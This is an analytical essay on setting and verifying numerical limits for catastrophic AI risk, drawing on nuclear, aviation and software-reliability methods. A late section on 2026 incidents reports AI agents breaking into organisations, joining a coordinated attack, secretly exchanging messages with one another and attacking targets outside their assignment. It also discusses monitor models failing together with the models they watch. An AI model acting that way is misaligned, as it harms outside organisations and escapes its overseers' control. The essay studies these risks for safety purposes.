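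Bostrom adds several complications, such as a better quality of life after the launch and a preference for earlier years of life over later ones. Long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses neither very fast nor very slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. He warns that a badly run pause could do harm, for instance by pushing development into secret military programmes, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

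All this concerns a danger that people face once, at launch. If the danger instead recurred every year, with a 1 in 41 chance of extinction each time, and ordinary deaths were as rare as he assumes, people would have a life expectancy of 40 years, the same as without superintelligence. Judged by life expectancy alone, the two situations would be equally good, even though humanity would last only about 41 years on average with the yearly danger. Hardly anyone would accept that, so life expectancy alone can't set a permanent limit.

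Critics mostly objected to the choice of what to count. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that people care about things that a tally of healthy years leaves out, such as their children's happiness or the world not ending. He also objected that nobody asks the patient in the surgery comparison. Bostrom replied that he was working out one part of a more complex moral view and would not endorse that part as a complete view.

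Other commenters pointed out that AI might leave people alive in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death, and that medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would justify waiting longer. In his paper's example, age-related decline falls by 90% within five years, and it might then make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years.

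The formula also does not account for who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the share of humanity the launch is expected to kill. Average life expectancy would then rise even if a launch were certain to kill 96% of people, provided the rest lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom has answered that the simple formula shows only when life expectancy rises, and that his later models allow for unequal gains and for people valuing extra years less as they live longer.

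### Avoiding the worst outcome

The opposite extreme is a precautionary argument based only on the worst possible outcomes. It relies on the maximin rule, which the philosopher John Rawls discussed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People who follow this rule choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying it to every decision would be absurd. The economist John Harsanyi objected that someone following it would have to turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane there might crash.

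Rawls thought the rule made sense only when people have no reliable way to estimate the probabilities, care little about gaining more than the safer option guarantees, and can't accept one of the riskier option's possible outcomes. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) uses these conditions to defend a limited form of precaution.

Extinction meets the last condition. How much people care about the gains depends on who they are. Jones's cautious utility functions suggest that well-off people would gain little even from enormous wealth, but a cancer patient might gain decades of life from a new drug.

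The maximin argument applies only when people don't know the probabilities, which limits its use in setting an acceptable yearly risk. If engineers could show that a regime's risk was 1 in 10,000 a year, for example, maximin would no longer apply. The argument is therefore strongest against a developer who claims a low risk but can't demonstrate it.

The argument also works only if there is a safer option, but the alternatives to a managed regime have their own risks. If every option might end in extinction, their worst outcomes are the same, and people have to compare how likely extinction is under each option.

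### A fair exchange of risks

A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, so if AI prevented just over 1% of those deaths, it would be expected to save more lives than it took. But the people it saved might live mostly in rich countries, while everyone would bear the risk.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks totals of this kind can't justify imposing a risk. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from everyone's right not to be put at risk by others. That right would make ordinary life impossible if it had no exceptions, since even careful drivers endanger pedestrians. Hansson therefore allows people to impose a risk on someone if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. One driver may endanger another because the other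 may do the same in return, and both benefit from being able to drive.

AI would fail this test if a few companies and countries kept most of the benefits. A farmer with no access to the new medicines would face the same chance of extinction as the owner of an AI company and get nothing for it. The owner's profits, however large, wouldn't make the exchange fair to the farmer. A managed regime might pass if it guaranteed everyone a worthwhile share of the benefits, for example through cheap medicines or a direct payment.

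How much risk people would accept depends partly on their income. In Jones's simple model, with the less cautious of his two bounded utility functions, someone with half the average American's consumption would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth. Someone with twice the average would accept less than 1%. So poor people might be the most willing to take the risk, but only if the growth reached them. If none of it did, and AI brought them no other benefit, they should accept no risk.

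Jones suggests in *What point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), that the AI entrepreneurs making the decisions may also tolerate more risk than the average person and so be more willing to gamble.

### Who could consent for everyone

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, but Häggström observes that AI companies have asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

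In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. If the same rule applied to AI, a single refusal anywhere in the world would be enough to stop it. Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks anything weaker shouldn't be called informed consent, because people can't opt out. Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would halt technological progress. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

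In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

No institution exists to hold such a vote, and a national election can't give consent on behalf of foreigners. A majority could outvote the people who gain least, so Hansson's requirement of a fair exchange would still matter after the vote. Children couldn't take part, although at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 a young child would lose about 75 times as much expected life as an 80-year-old. The older voter might also benefit sooner from new medicines.

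Consent to a permanent risk would have to be renewed, because everyone who voted for it would eventually die. Each later vote would also be less free than the one before if people grew more dependent on AI for their income and health care. HSE's idea of tolerable risk assumes that society keeps the risk under review, but a review would achieve little if people could not stop using AI without losing that income and care.

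People disagree about how much risk they would take. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. At 2% per release, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

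The general public would probably choose a much lower figure. Häggström guesses that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public how bad extinction would be, though not what chance of it they would accept. In a version of Parfit's comparison, only about a quarter thought that going from 80% of people dying to everyone dying was a bigger loss than going from no catastrophe to 80% dying. About three-quarters thought so when told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and very good future.

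Survey answers depend so much on how a risk is described that they are a weak basis for a numerical limit. A survey about AI would have to state what people would get in return for the risk and how long the risk would last. Even then, someone might accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year but refuse a risk of 1% per century, although the two are practically the same.

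## Numbers proposed for AI, and what AI companies and regulators use instead

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, bases his yearly limit for AI on nuclear engineering. In an interview reported in Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argued that if people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that present AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

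Russell compares a future with AI more powerful than people to a flight that the whole world boards and that never lands.

### From a meltdown to extinction

Russell's starting figure is much stricter than some nuclear rules. It matches HSE's aim for large releases of radioactivity, but a reactor can melt down without a large release. *Affirmative safety* (2024), which discusses how developers could show that high-risk AI is safe, cites the American figure for core damage, 1 in 10,000 a year. Dividing that by 10 to 100, as Russell does with his starting figure, would give a limit for extinction of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year.

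He has also used different starting figures. According to Koch in *Germansplaining*, he told a Munich conference in January 2026 that people accept a 1 in a million yearly chance of a meltdown, but he still gave 1 in 100 million for extinction.

The step down is harder to defend than the starting figure. It sets the permitted chance of extinction only 10 to 100 times lower than that of a meltdown, although extinction would kill millions of times as many people. HSE's reference accident would eventually kill up to 1,000 people. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, a limit of 1 in 10 million for that accident would become 1 in 80 trillion for an event that killed everyone alive. Russell's range allows 8 to 80 expected deaths a year. Comparing AI with all of the world's roughly 400 reactors, instead of one, would narrow the gap, but his limit would still allow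 at least 200 times as many expected deaths as the limit for the reactors.

Russell's range matches Kent's estimate of the yearly chance that an asteroid causes human extinction, and Koch's account of the Munich talk also mentions asteroids. If the range comes from asteroid risk, Russell is proposing something close to the lenient asteroid test, and the same objection applies, because the risk from AI would add to the risk from asteroids. Kent used radiation policy to derive a limit a million times stricter than the lower end of Russell's range.

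If the yearly risk stayed at Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million, humanity would have a 99% chance of lasting a million years. Its chance of lasting the billion years that the Earth may stay habitable would be practically zero at that limit and 37% at 1 in a billion a year.

### How far above the limit AI is

In Whitworth's article, Russell's claim follows a list of estimates from the heads of AI companies, including 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. None of these estimates has a time period, so they can't be compared with a yearly limit.

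Both ends of Russell's claim imply a present risk of 1 in 1,000 a year (100,000 times 1 in 100 million, or a million times 1 in a billion). A 10% chance of extinction over a century, spread evenly, gives about the same yearly risk.

On other occasions Russell seems to have skipped the conversion to a yearly chance. Koch reports that he called AI "off by a factor of 10m", which is 1 in 10 divided by 1 in 100 million. In New Delhi a month later he spoke of a factor of 10 to 50 million, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). A factor of 10 million is correct for a 10% chance only if the whole 10% falls within a single year.

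| Period that a 10% chance covers | Yearly risk | Multiple of 1 in 100 million | Multiple of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 in 10 | 10 million | 100 million |
| Ten years | about 1 in 95 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 100 years | about 1 in 950 | 100,000 | 1 million |

At least one estimate from inside an AI company specifies a time period. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, as Franzen reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). Spread evenly over the decade, that is at least 1 in 95 a year, so the risk would be at least one million to ten million times Russell's limit.

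Spreading the risk evenly is an assumption that people who expect a dangerous transition to superintelligence would reject. The estimates also mostly concern systems that developers haven't built yet, so "too dangerous to allow" is a claim about where development is heading. The estimates don't show that today's chatbots have a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of ending humanity.

Correcting the arithmetic hardly changes the conclusion. Even a sceptic's estimate of a 0.1% chance of extinction from AI this century implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 100,000, which is 1,000 times the looser end of Russell's range. To meet even that looser limit, the total risk over the century would have to be below 1 in a million.

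A limit on extinction risk also doesn't cover smaller disasters. Russell has described cyberattacks, a small engineered pandemic and other scenarios that could kill thousands or millions of people. He told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, which would amount to drawing an F-N line for AI point by point.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

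Few people who work on AI safety have proposed numbers like Russell's. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that the field has adopted safety practices without establishing a level of risk against which to judge the resulting assurances. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how companies and regulators could set such a level.

A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of a harm. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training. For example, the EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm. Risk is what people care about, but it is the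 hardest of the three to measure. Capabilities fall between the two, both in how hard they are to measure and in how closely they relate to harm.

Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. The company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then trace how a model could lead to harm and estimate the probability of each step. From this they work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down.

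For example, suppose a regulator allowed a 1 in a million yearly chance that somebody uses a model to start a deadly pandemic. Analysts might estimate that a group able to try this appears once every ten years, and that a capable enough model without safeguards would give it a 1% chance of success. Without safeguards, the yearly risk would be 1 in 1,000, so the safeguards could fail in at most one attempt in 1,000. If such a group appeared every year, they could fail in at most one attempt in 10,000. The company can test whether a model has the capability and how often its safeguards fail, but not how many groups will try.

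Koessler and colleagues give several arguments for starting from risk. A company that has written down its limit will find it harder to decide, after finishing an expensive model, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. The limit also gives the company a reason to act on its risk estimates and to spend its safety budget consistently. Because the limit concerns harm, it can stay the same as safeguards improve, whereas a rule that names a particular safeguard may soon be out of date.

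Their main argument against a strict limit is that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate. A strict limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates. This objection is especially serious for very small limits. In the pandemic example, an analyst who changed the chance of success from 1% to 0.1% would cut the estimated risk tenfold, and an outsider would have trouble proving the new figure wrong. General-purpose AI can also use the same capabilities for good and harm, so somebody has to decide how to weigh benefits, the cost of safeguards and uncertainty.

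For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now, and to use risk thresholds to help set them. As risk estimates become more reliable, companies could base decisions more directly on risk thresholds. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to choose the limits.

This compromise is sensible for deciding whether to release a particular model, but it is less suited to a permanent regime because a capability threshold has no yearly rate. Once a model passes its tests, the threshold doesn't limit how many years the model may run or how many similar models may run alongside it.

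SaferAI, a research organisation, goes further and asks companies to state the most risk they will accept as a probability and a severity. Its 2025 framework then uses measurements that indicate how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work. Each level of danger requires a matching level of protection, and a company that can't provide it has to pause. SaferAI argues that a company without a stated limit still sets an acceptable risk when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine that decision. With a stated limit, they could also see when the company had relaxed its standards.

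*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, recommends leaving a margin of safety below each threshold, comparing a model's risk with a suitable baseline, and involving people outside AI companies in setting the thresholds.

### What the companies have promised

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other means, and they have mostly chosen capabilities. In its April 2025 framework, for instance, OpenAI defined a "High" level in biology as the ability to give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological threat. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that it was unclear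 whether capability thresholds kept the risk acceptably low.

AI companies' safety reports mostly describe the remaining risk in words. In a 2025 report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in ways that lead to catastrophe, Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. A reader could take that to mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and couldn't add it to another company's "low" risk to get the total risk.

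In December 2025, SaferAI staff graded the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. The frameworks' thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

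SaferAI graded the companies against its own framework, so a low score partly reflects disagreement about what a framework should contain. The scores also measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. But the assessment includes a check on whether its standards are realistic. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54% overall and only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a tolerance and is the lowest of the four areas assessed. Companies can copy better governance from other industries, but nobody has yet worked out how to analyse AI risk well.

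Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. An estimate of the total probability of catastrophe that covers only the listed dangers will therefore be too low, by an unknown amount.

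### What the law asks for

European and Californian law now refers to these frameworks. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. Under the Code, a company defines tiers of risk according to what its models can do, and may also include estimates of the risk. It must then justify accepting the remaining risk. The company chooses the acceptable level of risk and the AI Office can question its reasons, whereas for British nuclear sites the regulator, ONR, sets the figures.

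California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. HSE's limit for a major industrial site also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum yearly frequency. California's definition uses the words "foreseeable and material" instead of a frequency.

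A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fine could discourage companies from making precise promises. Promising to keep yearly risk below 1 in a million would give prosecutors a definite standard to use against a company, which promising to keep the risk "acceptable" would not.

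### Marginal risk

Companies sometimes judge a model by its *marginal risk*, which is the risk it adds to what already exists. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's model, withholding a new one protects hardly anybody. Several of the twelve companies measure risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

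This reasoning can be correct for each company and still allow the total risk to grow dangerously. Suppose every new model raises the existing risk by 5%. Each increase looks unimportant, but 100 releases would multiply the risk by about 130, turning a yearly chance of 1 in a million into about 1 in 7,600.

Increases in percentage points add up as well. Koessler and colleagues give an illustration in which a company accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with its system's help. If that means 0.01 percentage points, 100 such decisions would add one percentage point.

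Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards across the industry weaken over time. Nuclear regulators would not let an operator run an unsafe reactor because another unsafe one was already running nearby. Ziosi and colleagues argue more broadly that new AI safety practices often depart from established risk management and may undermine it.

A fixed baseline would solve part of the problem. For its biology threshold, OpenAI compared a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a later model could not seem harmless just because it offered little more help than other recent models. But this comparison assesses only one model at a time, so a regulator would still have to add up the risk from all the models in use.

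### Dividing a limit for the whole world

Suppose governments agreed that the yearly chance of human extinction from all AI together must not exceed 1 in a million, and that 1,000 independent systems could each cause it. If they divided that limit equally, each system would be allowed a yearly chance of 1 in a billion. Under Russell's limit of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, each system would be allowed between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in a trillion.

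Without a world limit, a limit per model has the same gap as ONR's limit per site, because nothing controls the number of models. If each of the 1,000 systems were allowed a risk of 1 in a million a year, the combined risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year. The limit per model would also be the same whether a company ran ten copies of the model or ten million. Under a limit per company, the total allowed risk would grow as new companies entered the market, and a company could double its allowance by splitting in two.

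The American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours avoids the last problem, but the total risk still grows with the amount of flying. At 100 million flight-hours a year, the limit would allow one such failure every ten years. Regulators don't need to cap the number of flights because society can survive these failures and learn from them, but they would have to cap the total risk if the failure were extinction.

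The risk budget should also include the risk of launching each new model. If companies released 50 advanced models a year, each with a one-time 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, the launches would add a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year.

Equal shares may be stricter than necessary if the systems aren't independent. The chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so equal shares keep the total within the limit however the failures are related. But if all 1,000 systems were copies of one model and could only fail together, each could have the full 1 in a million and the total would still be within the limit. A regulator who didn't know which failures had a common cause would have to choose between forbidding some acceptable systems and risking a total above the limit.

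Adding up the shares also misses catastrophes that no system would cause alone. Two countries' military systems might each work as designed and still escalate a crisis by responding to each other. Regulators would have to reserve part of the budget for such interactions, and another part for stolen models and developers who ignore the rules. That second part could easily exceed everything else. If one unlicensed system had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing extinction, the total would be about 1 in 9,900 even if the other 999 systems were exactly at their shares. Making the shares ten times smaller would barely change that total, so regulators would do better to find the unlicensed system.

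Any method of dividing the budget would also favour somebody. Shares in proportion to present use would reward the companies that expanded first. In practice, an auction would let the richest companies and countries buy the right to create risk, while everyone else would be exposed to it. A regulator could instead give larger shares to more beneficial systems, but it would have to compare the benefits of a model that designs medicines with those of one that writes software.

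No international body has the authority to make these choices. HSE gave up on a total limit even for Britain's own nuclear programme. There are more AI developers than reactor operators, and they work in rival countries and change their designs far more often.

A single country could begin with the companies it regulates. Outside assessors could estimate each company's risk for the coming year, including planned launches, and the regulator could add up the estimates. When the total reached the national limit, a company that wanted to release another model would have to wait until it or another company retired an old model or made one safer. The companies would have a reason to check each other's estimates, because a rival that understated its risk would be taking part of the allowance they share.

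## Whether so small an AI risk could be shown

Regulators could enforce a limit on AI risk only if assessors could tell whether companies were meeting it. Suppose the limit were a 1 in a million yearly chance of human extinction. The simplest evidence would be a long record without a catastrophe.

Setting the chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe, (1 − r)^n, to 5% and solving for the yearly risk r gives

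r ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n years without a catastrophe, people can be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below about 3/n. This is an upper bound, like the ones for the collider, so the true risk may be far lower. Thirty years give a bound of about 1 in 10, and 3,000 years give 1 in 1,000. Experience alone would need three million years to support a claim of 1 in a million, which is far longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed.

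People have used AI chatbots widely for about four years. The approximation fails for such a short record, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% a year. Hardly anyone thinks the risk was that high, but their reasons must come from something other than the record.

Running many copies of a model doesn't help show that the total risk is small. If a million copies ran for a year without causing a catastrophe, and they could fail only independently, the upper bound on each copy's yearly risk would be 3 in a million. But the world would still be running a million copies, so the bound on their combined risk would be as useless as before. Extinction risk is even harder to estimate from the record, because anyone who checks it will find that humanity has survived, however high the risk was.

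### Multiplying failure rates

Engineers can estimate the chance of very rare accidents by multiplying the failure rates of parts, as in HSE's example of a reactor's pumps and shutdown system. This works if they know each rate and the parts fail independently. HSE describes how an assessor might ask for a second emergency pump if one isn't reliable enough. A power cut could stop both, so the assessor may then want one to run on electricity and the other on steam.

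Suppose each of two electric pumps fails in 1 of 100 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in 1 of 10,000. But if a power cut disables both in 1 of 1,000 emergencies, the true rate is at least ten times higher, and adding a third electric pump would barely lower it.

AI developers have the same problem when they use one model to monitor another. If the first model does something dangerous in 1 of 1,000 tasks and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous acts, multiplying the two rates gives a 1 in a million chance per task of a dangerous act that the monitor misses. If both models tend to fail on the same tasks, the true figure could be close to 1 in 1,000.

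### What testing can show about software

Even individual failure rates are hard to establish for software. In 1992 Britain's Health and Safety Executive thought that nobody could justifiably claim that a reactor's safety software would fail less than about once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Engineers can't test a program on every combination of inputs, and testing a representative sample supports only a modest claim about its reliability.

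Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability who had advised HSE on its document, explained the statistics a year later with a colleague. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. Someone with no other information about it should give it a chance of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours. It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. After 1,000 hours of perfect testing, the chance that it will last another million hours is only about 1 in 1,000.

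Fixing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers have to retest the program for a long time to be sure it is as reliable as before.

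A company's good record with earlier products adds little evidence that its next one will meet the requirement. If all n earlier products met it, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. This calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but AI companies build new models to do things their predecessors couldn't.

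Mathematical proofs can't show that the risk is so small either, because they cover a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini think the gain is not dramatic. They accept that very reliable software exists. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew this only from running a great many switches.

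*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability by statistical testing. AI models are probably harder to test than the software Littlewood and Strigini had in mind, because developers train them on data instead of writing out their behaviour, and no specification lists everything a general-purpose model should and shouldn't do.

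### The chance that the argument is wrong

A company might instead argue from theory that its AI is safe, as physicists did for the collider. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the chance of catastrophe only if the argument is sound. The full chance is

(risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed)

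Suppose a company argues that the yearly risk is 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if it does. The possibility of a flaw brings the total risk to just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the company's figure. If the company refined its calculation and claimed 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

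The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all biomedical papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted. Many flawed papers would still escape retraction. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, make dosing errors in about 1 to 2% of cases.

The risk could also be much higher for AI than for the collider if the safety argument is flawed. Even if the physicists' argument had been wrong, strangelets might not have existed. If an AI is capable of killing everyone and the argument that people can control it is wrong, there may be much less to prevent a catastrophe. If the risk in that case were 1 in 10, the total risk would be about 1 in 10,000.

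Ord and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a company's claim of a 1 in a billion risk is mostly a reason to expect a higher risk, because the true figure could be only slightly lower but much higher. They add that a second, independent argument would help, because it is less likely that both are flawed. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, both would be flawed only once in a million cases. For AI, it is difficult to make the arguments independent. If both relied on the same tests, and there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that those tests were misleading, this alone would contribute a risk of 1 in 10 million, assuming, as before, a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe if the arguments failed.

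The total risk over time depends on how often developers replace the system. If one system ran unchanged for 10,000 years, the chance of catastrophe in the original example would be about 1 in 1,000, because a sound argument would stay sound. If developers introduced a new system every year, each would need a new argument with its own chance of a flaw. The risk would then stay at 1 in a million a year and add up to about 1 in 100 over the same period.

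### How nuclear regulators use near misses

Accidents are rare, but their precursors are more common. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme to analyse these precursors since 1979. Plant operators must report certain safety failures by law. Analysts then enter the failures into a model of how accidents could happen at that plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. If a part was broken but no emergency occurred, they calculate how much the defect raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

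The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The highest figure among the significant precursors it describes is 3 in 10, for a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California in March 1978. A month later, relief valves stuck open at the Three Mile Island reactor that melted down the following year. The NRC's figure for the stuck valves is 6 in 1,000.

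In its simplest form, the method treats an event that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage as a thousandth of an accident. Analysts add up these fractions and divide by the number of reactor-years. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes the first results, in which analysts examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, identified 169 precursors and estimated the rate of severe core damage at about 1 in 430 per reactor-year. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was about 1 in 6,300, and analysts attributed the lower risk to more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer linked failures.

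A few events can account for most of the estimated risk. In the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 make up about 65% of the total. If operators had failed to report those two, the estimated risk would have been little more than a third as large.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI companies disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had taken several serious unauthorised actions. METR, which evaluates AI, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers three further break-ins, and Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

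The UK AI Security Institute also tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The company incidents involved unauthorised access to real organisations' computers, which is serious but very far from a civilization-scale catastrophe. To estimate a yearly catastrophe rate from them, analysts would first need complete counts of incidents and of the agents' opportunities to cause one, and they have neither. Sattison explains that American nuclear operators, by contrast, have little chance of hiding a failure, because inspectors work permanently at each plant and the penalties are severe. The Institute did count its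 runs, but simulations without safeguards don't show how often a model would do the same in normal use.

Analysts would also need the probability that each incident would become a catastrophe. If there were ten incidents a year and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming one, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 10,000; at a 1 in 10 million chance each, it would be about 1 in a million. Reactor engineers can list the safeguards that remain after an incident and check records of how often they fail. Nobody has comparable data for AI on the steps between a break-in and a catastrophe.

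AI systems also change too quickly to have a stable rate. The Institute's two results differ by a factor of nearly five, so an average would describe neither model. Sattison warns against inferring overall trends from the NRC's reports because the NRC's methods kept changing. AI assessors would face changes in both their methods and the systems they assess.

It is unclear how to count correlated failures. Counting the Hugging Face attack as 700 separate failures would exaggerate the number of independent events, while counting it as one would hide how many agents failed together. METR found that the supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so a risk estimate that assumed they would act separately would have been badly wrong.

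Incident records can refute a low risk estimate more easily than they can support one. If a company claimed that its agents would break into an outside organisation only once in 1,000 years, three break-ins within a year would virtually disprove the claim, but a year without any would be almost no evidence for it.

### Whether an unverifiable limit is still useful

A limit can guide design even if nobody can prove that a system meets it. HSE's restriction on software claims did this for reactors. Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once in 100 years, and its designers want the shutdown to fail no more than once in 10 million years. If they can claim no better than one software failure in 10,000 shutdowns, the software alone would allow one failed shutdown in a million years. They therefore need a backup that works at least nine times out of ten when the software fails. HSE insisted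 on simpler, hardwired backups in modern British plants, which engineers can test far more easily than they can prove that complex software is nearly perfect.

An AI regulator could likewise limit the reliability that companies may claim for AI monitors and also require a different kind of safeguard. But a reactor's backup only has to shut down one machine in a known place. If someone has copied an AI model to other computers, its developer may have no way to shut down the copies.

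A limit can also guide spending. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without large statistical trials. It argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice. A safeguard that would probably cut the risk tenfold may be worth buying whether the risk started at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

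None of this shows that a particular system is safe enough to run. Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical limits when engineers apply them to other risks, but they also wanted a rigorous demonstration that the software met them. Without one, a regulator can use the limit to reject systems that are clearly too dangerous but can't use it to approve the rest. (ANCOLD avoided this problem with dams by setting its flat limit at the lowest risk that engineers could realistically assure.)

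Researchers have begun to adapt the nuclear methods to AI. Ziosi and colleagues describe two proposals from 2025 that draw on nuclear power and aviation: SaferAI's framework, and methods by Wisakanto and colleagues for identifying and analysing AI risks. Ziosi and colleagues say that established risk methods are still used comparatively little for the most advanced AI, and that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus.

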